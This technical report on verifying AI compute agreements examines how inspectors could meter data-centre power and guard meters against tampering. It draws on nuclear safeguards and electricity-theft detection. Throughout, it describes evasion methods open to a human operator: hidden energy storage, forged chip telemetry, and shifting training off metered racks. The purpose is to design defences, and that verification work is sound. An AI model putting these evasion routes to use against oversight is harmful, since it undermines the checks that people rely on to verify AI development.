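*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports on 244 seal designs, 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds, after a median of 12 minutes to devise the attack, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar in price adding about a quarter of a second to the defeat time on average. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) describes an earlier study that tested 94 seals and defeated all of them.

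Seals can fail to protect a meter because inspectors miss signs of tampering. At a symposium in 2006, 71 experts on tamper detection did no better than chance at identifying packages that a college student had tampered with. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argues that a seal's value depends on how people supply, store, install and inspect it. Johnston expects that every seal will remain possible to defeat, but found that simple, inexpensive countermeasures almost always make tampering much easier to detect. Inspectors have to know which attacks to look for and practise finding them.

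These results matter particularly at a data centre, because an operator may have months alone with a meter, while a cargo thief has minutes. However, the operator must avoid being caught every time it tampers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by a research institute that studies AI agreements, argues that this favours the inspector, who needs to catch the operator only once. The argument depends on how clear the evidence is, because an operator can blame a scratched seal on a careless technician but would find it harder to explain a cable that bypasses the meter.

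### What nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, has long left equipment in facilities it does not control. Its methods are the closest precedent for protecting power meters.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a seal as one part of a system that also includes the container and the wire or other attachment. Inspectors have to examine all three. For a power meter, the container would have to enclose both the electronics and the sensor's connection to the cable, so that nobody could move the sensor to another cable without leaving a trace.

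Many seals rely on random patterns that are hard to copy. The agency's traditional metal seal has scratches and smears of solder inside its cap. Inspectors record the pattern before installation and compare it with the seal after removal. At the time of the handbook, the agency checked about 20,000 of these seals a year, but had to take each one back to its headquarters. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency has since adopted a seal with unique etched patterns, which inspectors can check on site with a special reader. MIRI similarly suggests embedding an inspector's electronics in clear resin with reflective particles and recording where the particles lie.

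Electronic seals can also record when someone opened them. One IAEA model sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and logs every opening. If someone breaks into its housing, it erases the cryptographic keys that prove its identity. Johnston recommends this general approach, which he calls "anti-evidence". The seal holds secret information from the start, and opening the seal destroys that information, so an attacker has no alarm to erase. Up to 32 of the IAEA's seals can share one connection. Each building at the Meta site has 12 main switchboards, so one connection per building could cover them all.

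A seal on a door cannot detect a hole in the side of the box. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, describe enclosures that can. Cuts show on anodised aluminium because its surface layer looks different from the metal below. Optical fibres in the walls stop transmitting light if someone cuts them. If the operator owns the cabinet and won't allow changes to it, inspectors can detect cutting and welding by comparing an eddy-current scan of its metal with an earlier one. Small enclosures are generally easier to check by eye than large ones, but everyday work can scratch both.

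### Signed data and cameras

The IAEA authenticates and encrypts data from unattended equipment because the data travels over connections the agency does not control. A digital signature lets an inspector check that a reading came from a particular meter and that nobody has altered it. If the signed message also includes the time and a running count, the inspector can recognise an old reading that someone has sent again. But the inspector cannot tell from a signature which cable the sensor was attached to or what was connected downstream.

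Missing data is harder to interpret because it could result from tampering or a fault. Johnston and Warner propose that equipment regularly send a short "all OK" message whose correct value only the inspector can predict. An attacker who blocks the message then causes an alarm instead of preventing one. The meter also needs its own battery so that the operator can't disable it by cutting its power. One of the IAEA's camera systems can run for about 48 hours without external power.

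By 2010 the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitors, and checking their condition every night. Cameras can show who opened a cabinet and what they did, although a loss of light makes the record inconclusive. An independent body tests all of the agency's authorised seals and unattended monitoring systems for vulnerabilities. This experience is good evidence that protecting equipment this way is practical, but weaker evidence that it works against a determined state, because nobody can count the successful attacks that went unnoticed.

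Operators may worry that the meters could be used to spy on them. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides vet, with the operator allowed to inspect a random sample of devices. Inspectors would read the data only on site, under the operator's supervision, which makes leaks less likely but delays the discovery of a violation. A compromise might be to send only status messages off site and keep the power recordings inside.

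### Searching for hidden cables and stores

Seals and signatures protect only the equipment that the inspector knows about, so someone also has to search for any cables or energy storage that the operator has hidden.

Unannounced visits give the operator less time to remove the evidence. Under one form of access, IAEA inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes at two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Two hours might be enough to disconnect a cable or reload software, but it is hardly enough to replace the power supplies in 2,300 racks.

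MIRI recommends X-raying components and comparing them with a known-good example, an established way to find counterfeit electronics. Inspectors could also take some components apart, destroying them if necessary. The survey, produced in a three-week research sprint, does not settle whether such teardowns would favour the inspector or the operator. It focuses on hidden communication equipment, such as an optical fibre less than a millimetre thick, whereas a useful energy store is much bulkier. Flattening the example rack's power draw takes about 72 joules of storage per GPU. NVIDIA's GB300 racks have 65 joules per GPU, and that storage already takes up about half the volume of each power supply.

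An X-ray cannot show what the equipment's software does. A software update might let a declared backup battery start smoothing the load. An inspector should therefore assume that any energy store physically able to smooth the load does so, whatever its declared purpose.

The inspector could also ask the operator to switch a large load on and off abruptly, and check whether the meter's reading changes as quickly. A gradual change would suggest a store downstream of the meter, but a sharp change would do little to rule one out, because the operator could disable a controllable store during the test.

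### The grid connection

Even a very large site has only a few grid connections, so an inspector can afford to protect the meter at each one with a strong enclosure, electronic seals and a camera. The sensors may be harder to secure. At high voltage, meters normally work through instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage down to safe levels and often belong to the utility. If someone alters a transformer, the meter will record the wrong power even if its own seals are intact.

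The utility may be a useful source of independent evidence when a government is inspecting a company. Under an agreement between states, however, the utility may answer to the state under inspection, so its billing data and fast recorders do not provide independent evidence. The inspector then needs separate sensors in the substation and that state's permission to install them.

An undeclared on-site generator could also supply the computers without affecting any reading, even if the inspector seals the meter on every declared one. So could power lines from a neighbouring site, like those between Southaven and Colossus 2. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical infrastructure and heat emissions. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a site that meters 100 MW but gives off 130 MW must have another supply.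 However, if the heat estimate is accurate only to within 10%, a 10 MW generator could go undetected.

Protecting the grid meter against tampering makes its energy total more trustworthy, but does little to show whether a flat reading reflects a steady computing load, because all the energy storage on the site is downstream of the meter and can smooth the power it measures. Satellite images can reveal large batteries, as at Colossus 2, but not capacitors inside racks.

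### Site feeders

The feeders inside a site are probably the easiest place to combine a useful signal with good protection. A site like Meta's has about 60 main switchboards in fixed positions, and staff have less reason to open them than to open servers. Smartt and Gastelum note that a whole room can serve as a tamper-indicating enclosure, with seals on the doors and coatings on the walls that reveal damage. Microwave or infrared sensors can detect people inside.

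Electricians will sometimes have to open a sealed switchboard in an emergency. The IAEA allows facility staff to attach its electronic seal themselves, provided that inspectors verify the seal before anyone removes it. A data centre could use the same rule for resealing a switchboard after repairs, with a camera recording the work.

Bypass wiring is a greater risk at a data hall than at the grid connection. A hall may have two or more supplies so that it can keep running during maintenance, and a cable from the next hall could feed a few racks. The inspector would have to meter every supply and trace the cables from the switchboards to the racks. The uninterruptible power supply and the racks could still contain undeclared energy storage, and a cabinet of batteries could look much like a cabinet of servers.

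### Racks

A site with 2,300 racks has far more meters to protect. If each rack needed sixteen current sensors, as in the earlier example with four of Flex's power shelves, the site would need about 37,000. Maintenance staff also work around the sensors every day. If they opened 1% of the racks each day and had to break a seal each time, they would break 23 seals a day, or about 8,400 a year, and each repair would be a chance to interfere with a sensor. By comparison, the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field worldwide in 2024. Inspectors would probably have to be stationed at the site or rely on cameras to watch most of the repairs.

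A separate power rack can make meters easier to protect against tampering, because an inspector can enclose sensors on its outgoing 800-volt cables without sealing the servers. A sensor on the busbar inside a conventional rack gets in the way of more repairs.

The power supplies also need protection, because the operator could replace an approved one with another that stores more energy. The IAEA's handbook describes tags made of reflective particles in a brittle adhesive, which crumbles if someone tries to peel it off. An inspector could put such a tag on each approved power supply and check randomly chosen racks for replacements. The tag would also have to cover the joints of the casing, or the operator could open the supply and change its contents.

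If the operator won't allow the inspector to open power supplies, a meter on their incoming side cannot rule out hidden smoothing.

### Probes on accelerators

An operator would find it hard to hide energy storage between a GPU and a probe on its supply cable. The board's own capacitors are far too small, so the operator would have to add a bulky store between the probe and the chip, where an inspector who opened the server could easily find it. However, the probe may miss some of the power a plug-in card uses, because the card can also draw power through its slot.

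Protecting so many probes inside the operator's equipment is difficult. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. If each server holds four GPUs, the Meta site has about 21,000 servers. Checking one seal on each server once a year would be about as much work as checking all the metal seals the IAEA handled annually. If accidents damaged 1% of the server seals each year, inspectors would also have to investigate about 200 suspicious seals a year.

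Baker and colleagues list the design of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem. An enclosure would have to let cooling and cables through and still allow technicians to replace broken parts. Even a perfectly protected probe can miss training if the operator has corrupted the reference recordings.

### On-chip telemetry

On-chip telemetry needs no extra sensors, but it reaches the inspector through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could report values without measuring anything, or replay readings from permitted work while the chip does something else.

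Robi Rahman, who developed the telemetry classifier with Sabiha Tajdari, has since written on Manifund, a research funding site, that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries could let an operator insert false readings. Rahman adds that any operating system running alongside the workload creates the same risk. The follow-up project will fit test machines with external sensors, including a Rogowski coil, Hall-effect sensors, microphones and a thermal camera.

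The risk of tampering depends on who is trying to hide the training. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents GPUs from an operator who owns them. The customer controls the programs that run on the chips but not the underlying system, so a cloud company can collect telemetry that its customers cannot easily forge. An inspector who trusts the cloud company could use these readings, but they offer no assurance against forgery if the cloud company is itself the operator under inspection.

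Rahman and Tajdari write that trustworthy telemetry would in that case require a protected path from the chip's sensors to the monitoring software and a way for the chip to sign each reading. The chip would also need secure boot, which allows only approved software to start. If existing chips cannot support these features, the operator might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

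Telemetry has some use even without these protections, because an operator who forges it has to make it agree with any outside sensors the inspector has installed. A mismatch would expose the forgery.

### Comparing the metering points

The meters that are easiest to guard also have the most room downstream for hidden energy storage. The table uses figures from the Meta site and lists probes and telemetry separately because they need very different protection.

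| Metering point | Number of devices | Operator's access | Dependence on the operator's hardware | What would expose interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Low, but the utility may have access | Low for totals; high for the cadence, because any store on site can hide it | Broken seals, camera recordings, more heat than the metered power explains |
| Site feeders | About 60, plus spare supplies | Moderate, mainly during maintenance | Moderate, because stores in the uninterruptible supply or racks can hide the cadence | Broken seals, camera recordings, cables found by tracing the wiring |
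| Racks | About 2,300 racks, perhaps 37,000 sensors | High, because staff work there daily | High on the incoming side; lower after the power supplies | Broken seals or tags, unannounced visits, X-rays and teardowns of power supplies |
| Accelerator, current probe | About 83,000 | Very high, because the probe is inside the operator's servers | High for installation; low for the reading itself | Broken server seals, camera recordings, failure to detect a known test workload |
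| Accelerator, on-chip telemetry | No added devices | Complete, unless the chip protects and signs its readings | Complete | Disagreement with an outside sensor, invalid signatures where the chip supports them |

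## Which combination of meters an inspector would need

No single metering point gives an inspector a reading that is both well guarded and unsmoothed. Combining meters at several levels can help, but each extra meter costs money and needs guarding. The cheapest plan that might work is one meter downstream of the site battery, and the inspector can add equipment where that falls short.

### One meter downstream of the battery

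A meter between the battery and the racks records the training cadence before the battery can smooth it. If the meter records no cadence over several days, the site is not carrying out a large training run. This conclusion holds only if every energy store is upstream of the meter, the meter covers every feed and samples fast enough to capture the cadence, the training is synchronous, and nobody has tampered with the equipment.

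If the site battery is the only energy store, all the storage is upstream of a meter on the battery's load side. This is no longer true if the uninterruptible power supply smooths the load or the racks contain large capacitors. The inspector then needs meters between the chips and the store nearest them, or on that store's own cable if it has one. To look for undeclared stores, the inspector would have to X-ray or dismantle some of the power supplies.

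At a large site, no single cable carries the whole computing load, so "one meter" means one layer of meters. Every power feed to a rack needs a meter, including the spares, which an inspector could easily overlook. Huntington and Tu describe racks with four feeds, any three of which can carry the full load, and an earlier generation with eight, of which six are enough. If the inspector metered only one feed, the operator could leave it idle and run the rack normally on the others. To find undeclared cables, the inspector can trace the wiring and compare the meters' total with the reading at the grid connection.

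Measurement speed depends only on which meter the inspector chooses. If an existing meter takes fewer than two readings a second or averages over more than half a second, the inspector can add a faster sensor to the same cable.

If the training has no cadence, a faster or better-placed meter does not help. The inspector could instead compare the current at the accelerators with recordings of the declared work, or restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, for example 128. The connection would be fast enough for text inference but too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Each group could still train a small model, but many groups together could not efficiently train a large one. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to read the operator's code.

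Seals, cameras and test runs of known training workloads make interference harder to hide. A second layer of meters also helps, because an operator who falsifies one layer's readings must make the other layer's readings match.

Even if all five conditions hold at one site, the operator may be using several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators towards distributed training, in which many facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each train the same model. Inspectors may therefore have to meter sites that are too small to complete a large run on their own.

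### Making two layers of meters agree

Reconciliation means checking that the energy recorded at one level equals the energy recorded at the next, plus losses and any energy that went into storage. For a given period, the unexplained difference is

$$D = E_{\text{up}} - \sum_i E_{\text{down},i} - E_{\text{loss}} - \Delta E_{\text{store}}.$$

$E_{\text{up}}$ is the upstream reading, the sum covers all the downstream meters, $E_{\text{loss}}$ is the estimated loss between the two levels, and $\Delta E_{\text{store}}$ is the increase in stored energy between them. If the operator is not cheating, $D$ is zero apart from errors. Only some kinds of cheating change $D$.

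| What the operator does | Effect on $D$ |
|---|---|
| Runs a cable from between the two levels to unmetered racks | Positive |
| Makes a downstream meter read low | Positive |
| Makes the upstream meter read low | Negative |
| Connects a hidden generator between the two levels | Negative |
| Hides a store between the two levels | Close to zero on average, but swings from moment to moment |
| Hides a store downstream of both levels | None |
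| Powers unmetered racks from a hidden generator | None |
| Makes both levels read low by matching amounts | None |

The possibility of hidden energy storage between two levels of meters is a reason to reconcile fast readings as well as daily totals. Suppose an uninterruptible power supply at the 100 MW example site secretly smooths a 30 MW swing. The meters upstream of it record a steady 100 MW, while those downstream record power alternating between 85 and 115 MW. The difference between the upstream and downstream readings swings by 15 MW in each direction every second, far more than any plausible meter error if the meters' clocks agree closely.

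Reconciliation cannot reveal anything that happens entirely downstream of the lowest meters, such as smoothing by hidden capacitors inside a rack.

### An error budget for 100 MW

How much an operator could divert undetected depends on the errors in $D$. The table assumes a 100 MW site with a 400 MWh battery and sixty feeders, and averages over thirty days. Its percentages are illustrative assumptions.

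| Source of error | Assumed size | Power it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grid meter | 0.2% of the reading | 0.2 MW |
| Feeder meters with independent errors | 0.2% each | 0.03 MW |
| Feeder meters with the same calibration fault | 0.2% each | 0.2 MW |
| Conversion losses | 1% of the power passing through | 1 MW |
| Battery charge at the start and end | 5% of capacity each time | 0.06 MW |
| Battery losses of 0.5 MW | 20% of the losses | 0.1 MW |

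The uncertainty about conversion losses matters most. One megawatt would power about four 230-kilowatt Vera Rubin racks, or twenty of the 49-kilowatt racks at Meta's site.

If the errors are independent, the inspector can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.03 MW. A grid meter ten times as accurate would lower this only to 1.01 MW, so the inspector would do better to spend the money on measuring losses. However, an operator who knows the errors may be able to push them all in the same direction. If the feeder meters also share a calibration fault, the errors would then add up to about 1.6 MW.

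Whether a hidden megawatt matters depends on the rule. Over thirty days, a megawatt supplies 2.6 × 10^12 joules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, that is enough for 5 × 10^24 operations. A hidden training run of 10^26 operations would take about twenty months at one site, or about one month if split across twenty such sites. More efficient chips would shorten both times. Under a strict cap on total computation, even one site's hidden megawatt could be too much.

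### What nuclear inspectors do with a difference

Nuclear inspectors face the same accounting problem with uranium and plutonium. A glossary page from the US Department of Energy gives their formula for material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE.$$

$PB$ is the stock at the beginning, $X$ the material that arrives, $Y$ the material that leaves and $PE$ the stock that inspectors measure at the end. The part in brackets is the ending stock expected from the records.

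For electricity, the stock is the energy in the battery. Suppose the battery starts the day with 200 MWh, and 2,400 MWh arrives from the grid. The feeders carry away 2,310 MWh and estimated losses take 48 MWh, so the battery should end the day with 242 MWh. If it holds only 230 MWh, 12 MWh is unaccounted for. This averages half a megawatt over the day, and the 12 MWh is well within the 24 MWh of uncertainty about losses.

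The inspector can learn more by repeating the calculation. A shortfall of 12 MWh a day adds up to 360 MWh in a month, but errors in reading the battery's charge at the start and end of the month can explain at most 40 MWh. A wrong estimate of losses could still explain the whole shortfall, because that error recurs every day.

Nuclear inspectors also distinguish items from bulk material. Sealed fuel assemblies are items that inspectors can count, so any nonzero material unaccounted for (MUF) indicates a problem, even if only a bookkeeping mistake. Powders and liquids are bulk material, for which measurement error makes some MUF normal. In a data centre, electricity behaves like bulk material, but inspectors can count accelerators and power supplies, and should investigate even one that is missing or extra.

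The comparison with nuclear material has two limits. Inspectors who doubt a measurement can reweigh a drum of uranium, but they cannot remeasure last week's electricity. The uncertainty also grows with the size of the site. At a one-gigawatt site, an uncertainty in losses equal to 1% of the site's power is 10 MW, enough to run about 3,100 accelerators in Vera Rubin racks.

### What utilities do about stolen electricity

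Utilities look for theft in the pattern of a customer's meter readings, but this fails if the customer bypasses the meter completely. *Electricity Theft Detection Using Smart Meter Data* (2015) explains that utilities in that case compare the energy a local transformer supplies with the total its customers' meters record. The difference includes genuine losses as well as any theft, and those losses vary with the current. The paper proposes a temperature-dependent model that uses transformer and customer readings to detect theft in an area.

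A data-centre inspector could also estimate losses from the load instead of assuming a fixed percentage. A simple version is

$$P_{\text{loss}} = a + bP^2,$$

where $a$ is what the equipment loses at any load and the second term is heating in its conductors. Suppose tests show losses of 2 MW at a load of 50 MW and 5 MW at 100 MW. Then $a$ is 1 MW, and the formula gives 3.6 MW at a load of 80 MW. An inspector who assumed 5% at every load would allow for 4 MW, which leaves the operator 0.4 MW to hide. The operator could still exaggerate the losses by running hidden equipment during the tests, so inspectors would have to watch them closely.

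*System for Accurately Detecting Electricity Theft* (2010), a patent application, describes a system that compares the current on the feeder with the total at the customers' meters, and the current at each transformer with the total for its own customers. The feeder comparison matters because a thief can connect an unauthorised transformer directly to the feeder, and comparing only the utility's own transformers with their customers' meters would miss that theft. Similarly, an inspector who compared only the hall feeders with the racks would miss a cable that leaves the switchgear before the hall meters. Comparing the hall feeders with the grid connection could reveal it.

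Comparing the power entering each feeder with the power reaching its racks can also show where power is going. If each of sixty feeders carries 1.67 MW, a 1% uncertainty in losses is 17 kW per feeder, less than half the power of one of Meta's racks. An inspector with meters on the feeders and all their racks could notice a single diverted rack. But unlike someone stealing electricity at home, who usually has access to one connection, a data-centre operator has access to all sixty feeders and could still gain about a megawatt by taking 17 kW from each.

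### Metering a random sample of racks

A site with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would have about 1,390 racks and, at four feeds each, about 5,560 rack feeds. At 230 kW a rack, it would draw about 320 MW, roughly three times as much as the 100 MW example.

An inspector might try to save money by metering 69 randomly chosen racks, about 5% of the total. If a fraction $p$ of all racks is breaking the rule, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

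$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of racks offending | Racks offending | Accelerators in them | Chance that 69 metered racks include one | Racks to meter for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5,000 | 97% | 59 |
| 2% | 28 | 2,000 | 75% | 149 |
| 1% | 14 | 1,000 | 50% | 299 |

These figures are for a meter that detects every violation in the racks it covers. If it detects only half of those violations, the chance in the first row falls from 97% to 83%.

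A smaller share of offending racks is harder to catch, but it also takes longer to do harm. If each accelerator performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would take more than six years to finish a run of 10^26 operations. An inspector who drew a new sample every month would have many chances to find them. If fourteen racks were offending, a single draw would miss all of them half the time, but twelve draws in a row would do so only about once in 4,000 attempts.

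All of this depends on the operator not knowing which racks have meters. If the meters stay in place and the operator knows where they are, its scheduling software can keep training off those 69 racks. The operator can then run undeclared work on the other 1,321 racks, which hold about 95,000 accelerators, with no chance of being caught. Choosing racks at random doesn't help if the operator can move the work afterward.

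MIRI presents the sampling formula as a way to find flawed devices. Random inspection is a good way to look for hidden energy stores and modified power supplies but a poor way to look for training, because an operator can move a computing job faster than it can remove hidden capacitors from a rack.

Frequent or randomly timed measurements make it harder to cheat on a metered rack, but they don't cover unmetered racks. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring either at random moments or so often that the operator can't practicably slow the chips before each measurement.

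The inspector could fit an identical sealed box to every rack and put working sensors in only some of them. But operators would probably want to examine the boxes for spying equipment, as Baker and colleagues propose, and could then learn which ones are empty. If every box works, the inspector can wait until the operator has committed to a schedule before choosing which recordings to examine. Examining only some recordings protects some of the operator's secrets but saves little money, because recording is cheap once the sensors are in place. At 20 four-byte readings a second each, the 5,560 feeds would produce less than 40 gigabytes a day in total.

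Covering every hall with coarser meters is a cheaper solution. A 320 MW site with 3 MW main switchboards, like those at Meta's site, would have about 110 of them. If each switchboard has a meter, a job moved to another rack or hall still draws its power through a meter. Inspectors can then check the racks for hidden hardware on random visits.

### The case for few meters and the case for many

About 110 switchboard meters are much easier to guard than 5,560 rack feeds, and inspectors could visit all the meters in a few days. Their recordings also reveal less about any one job. Metering at the switchboards suits a rule against large training runs, provided the cadence reaches them, because a large run should affect the total for at least one hall.

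However, one compromised switchboard meter could leave about 3 MW unmonitored, or roughly 900 accelerators, while a compromised set of meters on one rack leaves only 72. Finer meters also make it harder to hide a job among others. If an operator puts one training rack in each of fourteen halls, that rack makes up only 8% of its hall's load but almost all of the load recorded by a meter on the rack. Above all, meters inside the racks can be downstream of the capacitors.

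More meters also produce more false alarms, but this is manageable for the cadence detector. In the day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues, an honest load has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm. If the inspector ran the test separately on 1,390 honest racks, one or two might set it off. The inspector could bring the risk for the whole site back to 0.1% by raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 1.39 million. With the team's 5,000 reference windows, the strongest possible signal would then trigger the alarm after four five-minute windows instead of two, a delay of 10 minutes. A signal that only just reached the top 1% in every window would need nine windows instead of five, a delay of 20 minutes. False alarms would still be a problem if many honest racks ran the same periodic workload.

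When an inspector is verifying a cap on total computation, finer meters can reduce the uncertainty about overhead power. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would lower their tightest bound on hidden work from 0.059 of a machine's capacity to 0.030. For 100,000 accelerators, each with its own meter and verified declaration, the bound would fall from the capacity of 5,900 accelerators to that of 3,000. Both figures still depend on the bound's other conditions.

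Even then, checking each machine separately may not be enough. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's power reading is consistent with either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B. The second server's reading is consistent with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, which matches both readings. But the first server actually did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A, so half the work is hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest rejecting declarations that divide work between servers this inefficiently.

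The inspector also needs to check that the declared work took place. An operator could explain extra energy use by declaring the same job twice or by submitting code with calculations that it never ran, and more accurate meters would not help detect either. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicate declarations and examining the code for unused operations, and they consider the second harder.

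### Where to put the meters

An inspector should cover all the computing equipment with the coarsest layer of meters that still gives the necessary signal, and add finer meters only where storage or a strict limit requires them. The table applies this to three layouts. "Fast" means fast enough to record the cadence. The energy meters can be slower but need to be accurate.

| Layout | No large training runs | Cap on total computation |
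|---|---|---|
| Site battery only | Fast meters on every hall feeder, plus meters at the grid connection and on the battery for reconciliation | Energy meters at the grid connection, on generators, on the battery and on every hall feeder |
| Capacitors in the racks | Fast meters downstream of the capacitors in every rack, plus energy meters on the hall feeders for reconciliation | Energy meters at the grid connection, on generators and on every hall feeder |
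| Both | Fast meters downstream of the capacitors in every rack, plus energy meters on the hall feeders, at the grid connection and on the battery | Energy meters at the grid connection, on generators, on the battery and on every hall feeder |

In all three layouts, the hall-feeder meters should also cover spare supplies. If the uninterruptible power supply could smooth the load, the meters should be placed after it.

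Rack capacitors determine where the meters go under a ban on large runs. They hardly matter under a cap, because they store too little energy to change a daily total. For a loose cap, an inspector might need only the meters in the table and a count of the hours the chips are active. Baker and colleagues suggest counting those hours with electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server. A strict cap would also require inspectors to re-run declared work and measure the overhead of individual accelerators.

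The most expensive case to verify is a ban on large runs at a site with large rack capacitors. It might be cheaper to limit storage inside the racks and let the site battery do the smoothing. With 65 joules of storage per GPU, as in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, more than a third of a 420-watt swing remains on the incoming side at one cycle a second. Meters on the hall feeders could then record the cadence, and the inspector would need about 110 of them instead of sensors in all 1,390 racks. Vera Rubin racks store 400 joules per GPU, which would remove the swing entirely. The operator would have to replace the power supplies in those racks with ones that store less, and the halls' wiring would have to tolerate the larger swings.
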